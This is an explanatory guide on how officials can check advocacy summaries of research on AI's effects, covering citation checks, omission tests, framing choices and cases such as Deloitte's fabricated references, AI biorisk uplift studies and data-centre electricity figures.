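# Judging advocacy syntheses of evidence on AI's societal effects

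## What an advocacy synthesis is and how it can mislead

An advocacy synthesis is a summary of research that a person or group writes or commissions because they want a particular decision. AI companies, trade unions, industry associations, charities and campaign groups all produce them. Legislators and officials see much of the research on AI through these summaries, in policy briefs, consultation responses and open letters. A brief is any short policy document that contains a summary of research, whoever wrote it.

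Suppose an official has to advise a labour minister on whether to fund wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. The insurance would top up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The official has two briefs. The first author expects mass unemployment, cites research on entry-level hiring and forecasts from people who build AI, and asks for the money this year. The second expects a small, temporary rise in unemployment, cites the record of earlier technologies and models from banks and consultancies, and asks the minister to wait. The briefs share no sources. The official checks a handful of citations from each and finds that the studies exist and that both authors reported them correctly.

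Real forecasts differ by about this much. *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years, while the bank Goldman Sachs expects it to rise by roughly half a percentage point as workers adjust. The gap reflects disagreements about how capable AI will become and how fast it will spread through the economy, which a reader who compares only the reference lists will miss.

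Older and better-studied questions have the same problem. In the Slate Star Codex post *Beware The Man Of One Study* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote two short summaries of the evidence on the American minimum wage, like those found on partisan sites, one against raising it and one for raising it. Each cited well-known studies, meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies), a survey of economists and a letter to policy makers. Five hundred economists had signed one letter and six hundred the other. A reader who saw only one summary would think the question settled. Alexander advises distrusting an overwhelming case until a quick search has shown whether the other side has one too.

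### The terms

| Term | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary study | Research that collects or analyses data itself | Economists compare firms' payrolls before and after the firms adopt a chatbot |
| Synthesis | A summary that brings several primary studies together | A review of field experiments on AI coding assistants |
| Advocacy synthesis | A synthesis by or for a party that wants a particular decision | A data-centre operator's summary of research on electricity prices, which it sends to a committee that is drafting a grid levy |
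| Causal claim | A claim that one thing produced another, so that the outcome would have differed without it | "AI cut graduate hiring" |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the supposed cause | Graduate hiring over the same months if no firm had adopted AI |
| Preprint | A paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it | A paper on a new model's hacking skills that appears the week the model comes out |
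| Peer review | Scrutiny by other specialists, who advise a journal or conference on whether to publish | Two economists read a paper on AI and wages for a journal and ask for further checks |
| Conflict of interest | A stake that could sway someone's judgement of the evidence | An AI company's staff study job losses from its own product |

A synthesis is also different from a consensus, though writers of briefs often confuse the two. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes producing evidence, synthesizing it, and reaching scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence built up over time. Someone who writes "researchers agree" based on six studies is presenting a synthesis as a consensus.

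It is useful to know that a paper was peer reviewed, because it means some specialists checked it before publication, but this doesn't show that the paper is right. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) catalogued the sources in public comments to US agencies on AI. They recorded whether each paper had passed peer review but expressly declined to treat that as a measure of quality. Similarly, as Bommasani notes, the 2025 International AI Safety Report included unreviewed work and selected sources for originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. AI changes so fast that an official who read only peer-reviewed work would be reading mostly about models that newer ones have replaced.

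Conflicts of interest are easier to suspect than to prove. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. WIRED's sources were anonymous, and their account does not show that any figure OpenAI published is wrong, but it gives readers reason to ask which studies were never published. Readers can likewise ask whether a charity whose donors give because they fear AI would have published a reassuring result.

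### Why advocacy does not make a synthesis false

Whether a study is sound does not depend on who cites it. A good trial of AI tutoring is still good evidence when an AI company cites it. People who want a particular decision can also work carefully. The Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences, two British academies, ask that evidence synthesis for policy be inclusive, rigorous, transparent and accessible, and that its authors acknowledge possible sources of bias and try to limit them. A campaign group could meet these standards, but many don't, usually because of how they select evidence.

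The same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the evidence in it was selected. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both possibilities initially equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If the speaker always reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

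In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) use a computer model to study how selectively sharing real research can mislead. They had in mind the tobacco industry of the 1950s, which circulated independent research that suited it. In the model, simulated scientists try to find out whether a new treatment works better than an old one that succeeds half the time. The new treatment is in fact slightly better. The scientists test whichever treatment they currently favour and share their results. Policy makers start out doubtful about the new treatment and run no tests. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the scientists' real results that favour the old treatment. Under many settings the scientists correctly conclude that the new treatment is better, while the policy makers become nearly certain that it is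 not. Policy makers who listen to more scientists are harder to mislead.

These simulated policy makers are more gullible than a good official, because they take each result at face value without allowing for the propagandist's motive, and they can count a result twice when it reaches them by both routes. The model therefore gives little information about how often real officials are fooled, but it fairly represents someone who reads a reference list without asking how the author chose the entries.

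Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. An official who already knows the best case for her own view and learns an awkward fact from the other side still has to take that fact into account. He thinks two opposed advocates serve a listener almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. Most policy questions about AI have more than two, and a debate between two camps can easily miss the right one.

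### Neutral authors can mislead too

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is a synthesis that isn't meant to promote a particular decision. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its forty members promise to evaluate data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. They also state that they cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and choosing those took judgement. Limiting the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) to emerging risks took judgement too.

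Within days, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel named its donors but published no declarations of its members' interests, and did not explain how it ranked its topics. They also found that it smoothed over disagreement among its members, and that it warned about developers assessing their own systems while relying heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capability. They added that missing declarations are not evidence of capture, and disclosed that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

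In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The UN panel instead describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who set the objectives. Salvaggio thinks this steers policy away from holding developers to account. He may be making too much of one passage, since he also quotes the panel naming design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. But he is right that defining AI involves choices, and that readers who trust the panel to be neutral are unlikely to notice them.

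Even-handed reporting can also mislead. According to Weatherall and colleagues, journalists who try to be "fair" about a scientific controversy can have the same effect on public belief as the propagandist. People also use neutral evidence to argue for action. When the United Nations (2026) announced the panel's findings, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to use them "to act together, and without delay". He is entitled to do that, but an official who later reads in a brief that "the UN's scientists call for immediate action" should know that Guterres made that call, not the scientists.

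### Issue advocates and honest brokers

The usual names for these two ways of giving advice come from *The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single preferred outcome. An honest broker makes "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (as quoted from the book in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*) and leaves decision makers to narrow it by their own values. In Pielke's online series *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the model broker is a travel website, which shows customers their options without telling them which to choose.

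In a talk reported by The Working Waterfront, a newspaper, Pielke explained the roles using the example of a visitor who asks locals where to eat. An issue advocate sends the visitor straight to McDonald's, and the visitor might wonder whether the advocate owns stock in the company. An honest broker gives the visitor a list of restaurants. A pure scientist offers the government's dietary guidelines and takes no interest in where the visitor eats. A science arbiter answers the visitor's specific question, such as which places serve lobster on the water.

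In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), he calls the issue advocate's role a noble one in any democracy. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts present themselves as pure scientists or arbiters while using their scientific authority to push a cause. An official who sees a trade association's letterhead can allow for the association's interests, but it is much harder for her to allow for a preference that the author has hidden.

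Some scholars doubt that honest brokers exist. In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Dotson (2022) revives the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that no expert has the time, the information or the value-free standpoint to identify the correct policy. Lindblom preferred a "thoughtful partisan", who accepts that all analysis serves some interests over others and uses it to help solve shared problems. This is a good objection to treating "honest broker" as a certificate of neutrality. The distinction is still useful for reading documents, because an official can see how many options a document leaves open without knowing its author's motives. The number of sources is a weaker guide, because an author can cite very widely in favour of one option. Tran and colleagues assign commenters on AI rules to Pielke's roles partly by the number and variety of sources they cite, but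 they acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses.

Both briefs on the official's desk are issue advocacy. A broker's paper would list wage insurance alongside retraining grants, hiring subsidies, closer monitoring of the labour market and doing nothing yet, with the likely cost and consequences of each. Pielke thinks committees do this better than individuals, since every individual has blind spots. The Oxford Martin School's *Badgers, bees, beams, floods, and hormones* argues for policy-neutral evidence statements that researchers prepare before officials need them, particularly on topics where vocal advocacy groups disagree. If no such statement exists, the official has to check the advocates' work herself.

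### Three places to look, and the order of work

A brief can mislead without containing a false sentence, through what it cites, how it frames the findings and which causal claims it accepts. Fabrication is risky and, as Weatherall and colleagues argue, often less effective.

Selective citation means citing studies because of what they found and leaving out comparable studies that found otherwise. The alarmed brief might cite every paper that shows a fall in entry-level hiring and none that shows hiring holding steady.

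Framing is an author's choice of baseline, denominator, time span, outcome and burden of proof when presenting a finding. The same number of lost jobs can look enormous as a share of junior programming jobs and trivial as a share of all employment. An author may also cite an estimate of task exposure, meaning how much of a job's work AI could do, in a paragraph about layoffs and let readers mistake it for an estimate of job losses.

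Causal claims go wrong when an author has no good account of what would have happened otherwise. If interest rates rose while firms were adopting AI, a fall in hiring may have had little to do with AI. A reassuring brief contains a similar mistake if it presents the recovery of employment after earlier technologies as proof that employment will recover after AI.

The official can work through both briefs in this order:

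1. List the claims. Write out each factual claim that the recommendation depends on, in one sentence, and mark the causal ones.
2. Check the citations. Open the source behind each claim, see whether it supports the claim, and search for comparable studies that the author left out.
3. Check the framing. Restate each finding with another reasonable baseline, denominator or time span, and see whether it still supports the recommendation.
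4. Check the causes. For each causal claim, ask what the counterfactual is and how the researchers estimated it.
5. Decide whether the remaining disagreement deserves a formal procedure: a systematic review, whose authors fix and publish their rules in advance; an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on a test and report the result together; or a red-team review, in which appointed critics look for a document's faults.

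The easiest steps come early because there is no point in arguing about the denominator of a figure that isn't in the cited paper. Both briefs have to go through every step, including the brief whose recommendation the official already likes. The dispute often shrinks along the way, for example when one brief turns out to be about entry-level hiring over five years and the other about total unemployment over ten. The remaining disagreement may not be about evidence. Two people can agree on every forecast and still differ over how much public money to spend against a harm that might never arrive, and a review of the research can't settle that for the minister.

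## Checking a brief's citations and finding what it leaves out

Checking citations is slow, so an official should begin with the few that the brief's recommendation depends on, which may be five out of eighty. She opens the source behind each claim and gives the claim a row in a claim table with five columns: the claim, the type of claim, the source cited, what the source found, and whether that finding supports the claim.

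In an invented example, a company that sells AI tutoring software sends ministers a brief that reads, "Three in four teachers now use AI. It saves them six hours a week and raises pupils' marks, and within five years it will close the gap between rich and poor schools. Ministers should fund it everywhere."

| Claim | Type | Source cited | What the source found | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
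| Three in four teachers use AI | Descriptive | The company's survey | 75% of the customers who replied had tried an AI tool at least once | No. Customers are not typical teachers |
| It saves them six hours a week | Causal | A magazine article about a trial | In the trial, teachers guessed at savings of two hours on average and six at most | Only a weaker claim |
| It raises pupils' marks | Causal | A trial in thirty schools | Marks rose on homework that pupils did with the software, but not in exams without it | Only for homework |
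| It will close the gap between schools | Forecast | None | Nothing to check | No |
| Ministers should fund it everywhere | Recommendation | None | Nothing to check | Evidence can inform this but cannot settle it |

The first column should keep the brief's own wording, including words like "could" and "will", because a source often supports one and not the other. A sentence that makes two claims needs two rows. The official should fill in the fourth column from the study itself before she fills in the fifth, or she will tend to read the study looking for the claim. If the brief cites a magazine article, she should trace it back to the trial. In the last column, "does not support" does not mean "false", and she needs a separate entry for sources she could not get.

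For each row, she asks whether the source exists, whether it still stands, whether its findings match the claim, and whether it is independent of the other sources in the table. She asks these questions roughly in order of how much work they take to answer, starting with the least.

### Sources that do not exist, or no longer stand

In July 2025 the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the federal employment department on the system that penalises job seekers who break the conditions of their benefits. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $290,000 fee after Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors, which he blamed on AI. The errors included references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

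The department (DEWR) later released its emails about the report. Three days before the final version was due, a staff member sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", most of them broken links in footnotes. Testing links could not have caught the worst errors, because the invented books and articles had no links.

After a journalist's enquiry in August, DEWR staff checked each footnote, marked it "Accurate" or "Review required", and added a note and, where they could find one, a link to the real source. Six footnotes cited a nonexistent book about the welfare agency Centrelink, each with its own page range. The citation of an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney gave the right journal, year and issue but the wrong title. Deloitte had also cited a real court case under the number of an unrelated migration case and quoted from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs.

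This is a good model for checking that sources exist, but it has two weaknesses. First, "Review required" covered a misspelt first name, a book dated a year late and a book that does not exist, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how bad the report was. The checkers also passed the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in some rows and caught it in others. Second, the form had no column for what each source found, so the checkers would have marked a real article "Accurate" even if it contradicted the claim. The journalist had raised a case like this, objecting that Deloitte cited Carney in support of a modular computer system when Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". A checker would have to read Carney to judge Deloitte's reply, which called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and said that a modular system would leave more room for individual treatment.

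Deloitte at first said the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. It replaced all six citations of the missing book with one real chapter, without page numbers. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported Rudge's complaint that the revised version replaced a single invented reference with five, six or more new ones. When a sentence keeps its wording while its sources change, the author probably did not get it from those sources. The official should treat such a claim as unsupported until she has read the new ones. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

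A source can also exist but deserve no weight. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder reported that he credited the tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. Those were striking figures for people arguing that AI speeds up science. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the preprint, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

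In May 2025, MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data behind Toner-Rodgers's paper or in the truth of the research. Privacy law kept the university from disclosing what its review had concluded, so outsiders do not know exactly what was wrong. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists acknowledged in the paper, asked people to stop relying on its findings in academic or public discussion.

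The Congressional Research Service had published its paper seven weeks earlier. A brief written that spring could have cited the preprint or the research service's paper in good faith. On the day of the statement the preprint was still on its server, because only the author could request its withdrawal and he had not done so. The page where an official finds a paper may therefore carry no warning. She can search for the title together with "withdrawn", "retracted" or "correction", and check whether the brief cites the latest version. If she finds a problem, she should also look for other rows in the table that rely on the same paper through another source.

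### Sources that do not support the claim

It takes longer to catch a citation to a real, current paper whose findings do not support the claim. In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger spent many thousands of words on one such case, the biological-risk citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source (publish so that anyone can download, run and modify them), at least at first. One of its reasons was that such models might help people make biological weapons. The blogger worried about laws against open-source AI, so this was one interested party checking another, and the audit needs the same checks as the paper.

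The blogger first set out what would count as evidence. A model adds to the danger only if people could not easily get the same information elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook, and if lacking that information is a real obstacle. The blogger compared this to building an atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

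The blogger then followed every citation on biological risk in the paper that could be found. Some were background on what AI could do in chemistry, from experiments that used tools into which human experts had built much of their own knowledge. Others were AI companies' own documents. The paper credited OpenAI's model GPT-4 with re-engineering "known harmful biochemical compounds", but the passage the blogger found in OpenAI's documentation concerned compounds that were publicly available online. The paper also cited Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 2, on which experts had spent more than 150 hours. Anthropic had published its conclusion that the effect was small but would probably be large in two or three years, but not the data behind it.

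That left two research papers. One, an overview, left open whether chatbots would add anything to what people could find online, described the risks as "still largely speculative", and called for careful experiments. The other reported an experiment in which three groups of students without advanced scientific training were asked to get dangerous information out of several chatbots, and they got a good deal of it. The paper needed to show that the chatbots gave the students something they could not have found by searching, but no group tried the same task with only a search engine, so nobody can tell whether they did.

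This experiment also shows why the independence of sources needs its own check. The paper cited it twice, for two different claims. The overview relied on it too, as did the organisers of an expert meeting whose statement the paper also cited. The Center for AI Safety, a charity, cited it in a separate paper on catastrophic risks. The footnotes appeared to offer several sources pointing the same way, but these traced back to one experiment without a control group and a company's unpublished tests. An official can check for this on paper by drawing a line from each source to the primary study it depends on, then counting the primary studies.

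The blogger also pointed out that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded the centre behind the paper and several of the groups it cited. The blogger suggested that the foundation might have made an honest oversight or might have got the science it wanted. Critics replied that it had also funded research concluding that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. An employee of another organisation it funds could think of only one project that the foundation had asked for. A shared funder is a good reason to look for studies by groups it doesn't fund, but it is weak evidence that any one study is wrong.

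### The reply, and the objections to the audit

The blogger had also criticised a newer experiment, apparently by the same team, on a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. It too had no search-only group. One of its authors, not speaking for the whole team, agreed that a search control would have made the work substantially more rigorous and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open-source models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by its main point, that future models would work less like a search engine and more like a cheap expert tutor, able to explain experimental design and help when something went wrong.

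When the team posted a revised version, they said that extra training on scientific papers had not changed the model's behaviour. The blogger could find no experiment in the paper that could have shown this. The official should therefore record in her claim table which version of a preprint she read.

Other readers thought the audit had itself exaggerated the paper's claims. The paper was mainly about models more capable than those of 2023, and a footnote expressly declined to claim that existing models were already too risky. It did not recommend banning current open-source models, but asked developers to assess the risks and hold back a model if these outweighed the benefits. One critic who checked the disputed passages found two of them somewhat misleading. One of these mentioned "significant potential" for biosecurity risks from Claude 2, although Anthropic's warning concerned later models.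 The critic nonetheless thought it an exaggeration to say that the paper vastly misrepresented the evidence. The blogger conceded that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but complained that the paper itself blurred the same distinction. Its general recommendation, for instance, was that it would be prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous.

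Someone who worked for the team behind the experiments also said that researchers in this field often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so the public record may understate what they know. The blogger answered that an organisation asking for laws on the strength of secret information must make sure the reasoning it does show is beyond criticism. It's not obvious how a claim table should handle secret evidence. An official inside government may be able to ask for a confidential briefing, but if she can't, the honest entry is "could not check".

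The audit is correct on its narrow point that the citations did not show that 2023 chatbots gave a novice more help than a search engine, and the author who replied conceded this about the newer experiment. But "some future models will give novices dangerous help" is a forecast, and the lack of a control group in 2023 is little evidence about whether it will come true. The two claims belong in separate rows. A forecast needs reasons to expect the change, such as a measured trend, and the blogger was right that an experiment on current chatbots is an odd substitute for those reasons.

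### What later evidence showed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that includes the missing control group. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI chatbots and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the safety filters off. People who did not know each participant's group judged whether each task had succeeded.

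Only 4 of 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three tasks that formed the core sequence, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

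An opponent of regulation would also be wrong to write that "a randomised trial found that AI does not help novices". So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect, and the pooled range includes both a modest drop and more than a doubling. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have replaced. It supports the narrower claim that mid-2025 models did not help novices much with a complete laboratory procedure, and may have helped them a little with steps along the way.

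AI companies now treat some of their models as a serious concern in this area. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. These classifications are developers' judgements about their own products, and the blogger's 2023 questions about what the comparison was and who else can see the results still apply.

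Even so, the 2023 forecast looks better now than its citations justified at the time. An official who had marked it "false" because the footnotes were weak, rather than "not supported by these sources," would have made a mistake. So every row should include the date of the check and, for claims about what AI can do, the models the researchers tested. If the decision is still open a year later, she should recheck those rows.

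### How often the two sides cite different research

A brief can pass all of these checks on what it cites and still leave out half the research, as the two briefs on wage insurance may have done.

American data suggest that one-sided reference lists are common. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang analysed the papers cited in congressional committee documents and in publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides, partly because a paper with a single citation cannot be. To allow for that, they kept each paper's number of citations and calculated the overlap expected if citations were unrelated to party. It was 12 to 13%, about double the real figure. Among papers with at least two citations, the overlap was 31% in Congress, where they expected 59%, and 21% among think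 tanks, where they expected 51%.

The two parties also work on different subjects, which could account for some of the gap, but the overlap remained low when the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute had each written about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both lists. The Urban Institute cited several papers on the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but papers on employment and labour supply. A citation check on either document could find no errors and still miss that each side had chosen a different outcome to read about. An official comparing two briefs should therefore write down which outcome each cited study measured before accusing either author of leaving something out.

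If two opposed briefs on AI share a source, it is a sensible place to start reading. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that other scientists cited papers used by both sides much more often than papers used by only one. The papers used by both sides were also older and less often preprints, and the differences persisted when the researchers compared papers on nearly the same topic. Opposed briefs may not share a source, though. Only 6.7% of papers had citations from both sides, against an expected 14.1%. In computer science the overlap was only 20 to 25% of what Furnas and Wang expected, against roughly half in economics. They also warn that the two sides may read the same paper differently. Their findings come from American party politics, which corresponds only loosely to disputes about AI.

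In a study of AI policy, Tran and colleagues extracted the citations from 2,664 public comments to US agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. They report how much evidence each kind of commenter cited and how much of the cited research was the commenter's own.

| Commenter | Estimated citations in a comment of typical length | Share of cited research papers from the commenter's own organisation | Preprints as a share of those own papers |
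|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7 papers) |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| Universities | 9.6 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Individuals | 2.5 | not reported | not reported |

Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation, and mostly cited websites. Counting citations of their own websites as well as their own research, 56% of commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade bodies, so the check for independence applies to every kind of organisation, not only companies. A campaign group that cites three of its own reports has given the reader one source, and a university team that cites three of its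 own papers may have done the same if they all use one dataset.

Tran and colleagues found that preprints made up 42% of the citations to research. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once they allowed for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. Of the distinct preprints, 44% later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and that figure will probably rise because many were recent. An official checking a brief on AI can therefore expect much of the research it cites to be papers that may still change.

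We can't tell from this study how often commenters leave out unwelcome findings, because Tran and colleagues recorded what commenters cited, but not what the cited studies found or what the commenters used them to argue. To detect omission in a particular brief, somebody has to look at the studies it doesn't cite.

### A test for omission

Before looking at any results, the official writes down which studies would be eligible, specifying the question, the outcome, the kind of people or firms, the earliest date and the minimum standard of study design. She then searches for them, starting with the opposing brief's reference list because it is the quickest source, then checking any recent review and newer papers that cite the ones she already has. A systematic review follows formal search rules, but a rough search is often enough to expose a badly lopsided brief.

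Suppose she finds 40 eligible studies, 20 that support the brief's conclusion and 20 that go against it. The brief cites 10 of them, and 9 of those support its conclusion. How often would that happen if the author had picked 10 at random?

There are 847,660,528 ways to choose 10 studies from 40. If 20 of the 40 agree, then 3,359,200 of those choices (167,960 × 20) contain nine that agree and one that does not, and another 184,756 contain ten that agree. Together these make up about 0.4% of the total (3,543,956 choices), or roughly one chance in 240. The same method gives 3% for eight or more and 14% for seven or more. So she should not read anything into a seven-to-three split, but should want an explanation for nine to one.

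Whether a one-sided reference list is suspicious depends heavily on the literature. If 30 of the 40 studies on a question supported the brief, ten chosen at random would include nine or more supporting studies about 20% of the time, so such a list would be ordinary. Counting the "for" and "against" citations inside a brief is therefore nearly useless without a search outside it. The comparison also requires reasonably separate studies. Five papers on one dataset should count once, or the reader will mistake one finding for five.

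A small probability only rules out random selection, and no competent author selects studies at random. The most respectable alternative explanation is that the author left out weak studies, such as those with no control group, tiny samples or obsolete models, as good authors should, and the rest happened to agree. The findings on Congress and think tanks suggest how much quality might matter. Among papers cited only by left-leaning think tanks, 44% were in the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 38% of papers cited only by right-leaning ones. For Democratic and Republican committees, the figures were 48% and 44%. These differences seem too small to explain most of the separation between the two sides, though citation counts are a crude measure of quality.

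To check a single brief directly, she can write down a few quality criteria, such as a comparison group, a minimum sample and models released since a certain date, and then apply them to all 40 studies, including the ones in the brief. It helps if a colleague gives her only the methods sections, so she grades each study without knowing its result. Then she repeats the calculation on the studies that pass.

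If 14 studies meet the quality criteria and 12 of them support the brief, choosing 10 of the 14 at random gives nine or more supporting studies about half the time. Quality then accounts for the brief's nine-to-one split, and the author has done nothing wrong. If the 14 instead split seven to seven, at least two of the nine supporting studies the brief cites must fail the criteria, and it has left out at least six sound studies that disagree. Quality cannot explain that unless the author was using some other defensible standard.

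She can find out by sending the author the titles of the missing studies and asking why they were left out. An author who excluded them on principle should be able to state the rule in a few sentences, and she can then check whether the brief's own sources meet it.

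## Checking the framing: baselines, denominators and the burden of proof

A claim can pass every citation check and still mislead, because the author chooses how to express it. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI models and many online services, are a good example. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes figures on their electricity use that are equally useful to campaigners against new data centres and companies that want to build them.

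### One set of figures, stated five ways

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that world use will rise from 28,200 to 33,600 terawatt-hours over the same years, and that data centres will make up about half of the growth in American demand. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed British data centres could together need 50 gigawatts. This is a rate of use at one moment, and it is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak. An author can turn these numbers into any of five statements.

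| Statement | Working |
|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity use will nearly double in five years | 950 ÷ 485 = 1.96 |
| Data centres will use less than 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 | 950 ÷ 33,600 = 2.8%, up from 1.7% in 2025 |
| Data centres will account for about 9% of the growth in world demand | 465 ÷ 5,400 = 8.6% |
| Data centres will account for about half of the growth in American demand | The IEA's own forecast |
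| Proposed British data centres could need more power than the whole country uses at its peak | 50 gigawatts against 45 |

Which statement an official needs depends on what she is deciding. The share of world use is a sensible start for world climate policy, but she needs the share of growth in her own country to plan power stations and the local load to approve a grid connection. The IEA stressed in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but have much larger local effects. Nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters.

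The British figure needs the most care because it adds up proposals, and developers will not build everything they propose. The IEA also notes that developers often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first and fill the buildings with computers gradually. Even the figures for current use are estimates, and the IEA (2026) calls the data on the sector patchy in its full report.

In its newest outlook, from November 2026, the agency projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If the forecast for total world demand stayed the same, that would be 3.0% of world use and 9.5% of growth, so the five statements would hardly change.

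### Six choices to check

A bare number means little until the author compares it with something. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, which it described as slightly more than Japan uses today. *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the same report, puts this at just under 3% of world consumption. An author can make it look smaller still by dividing by the number of requests. The IEA says that a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does in the same time. If AI answered every ordinary internet search this way, the total would be under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. But generating video, or running an AI agent on a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

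*Gross or net.* The 950 terawatt-hours are a gross figure, which counts the electricity that data centres use but not any energy that AI saves elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, three times the 1,200 that data centres use that year in its central case. A company that cited these figures to claim that AI will save more energy than it uses would be comparing a forecast of use with a potential saving, which will arrive only if firms and governments overcome the barriers to adopting these tools. The comparison would also leave out economic growth. The IEA thinks that AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035 by making economies grow faster, which could cancel the savings, so a net figure depends on which effects it includes.

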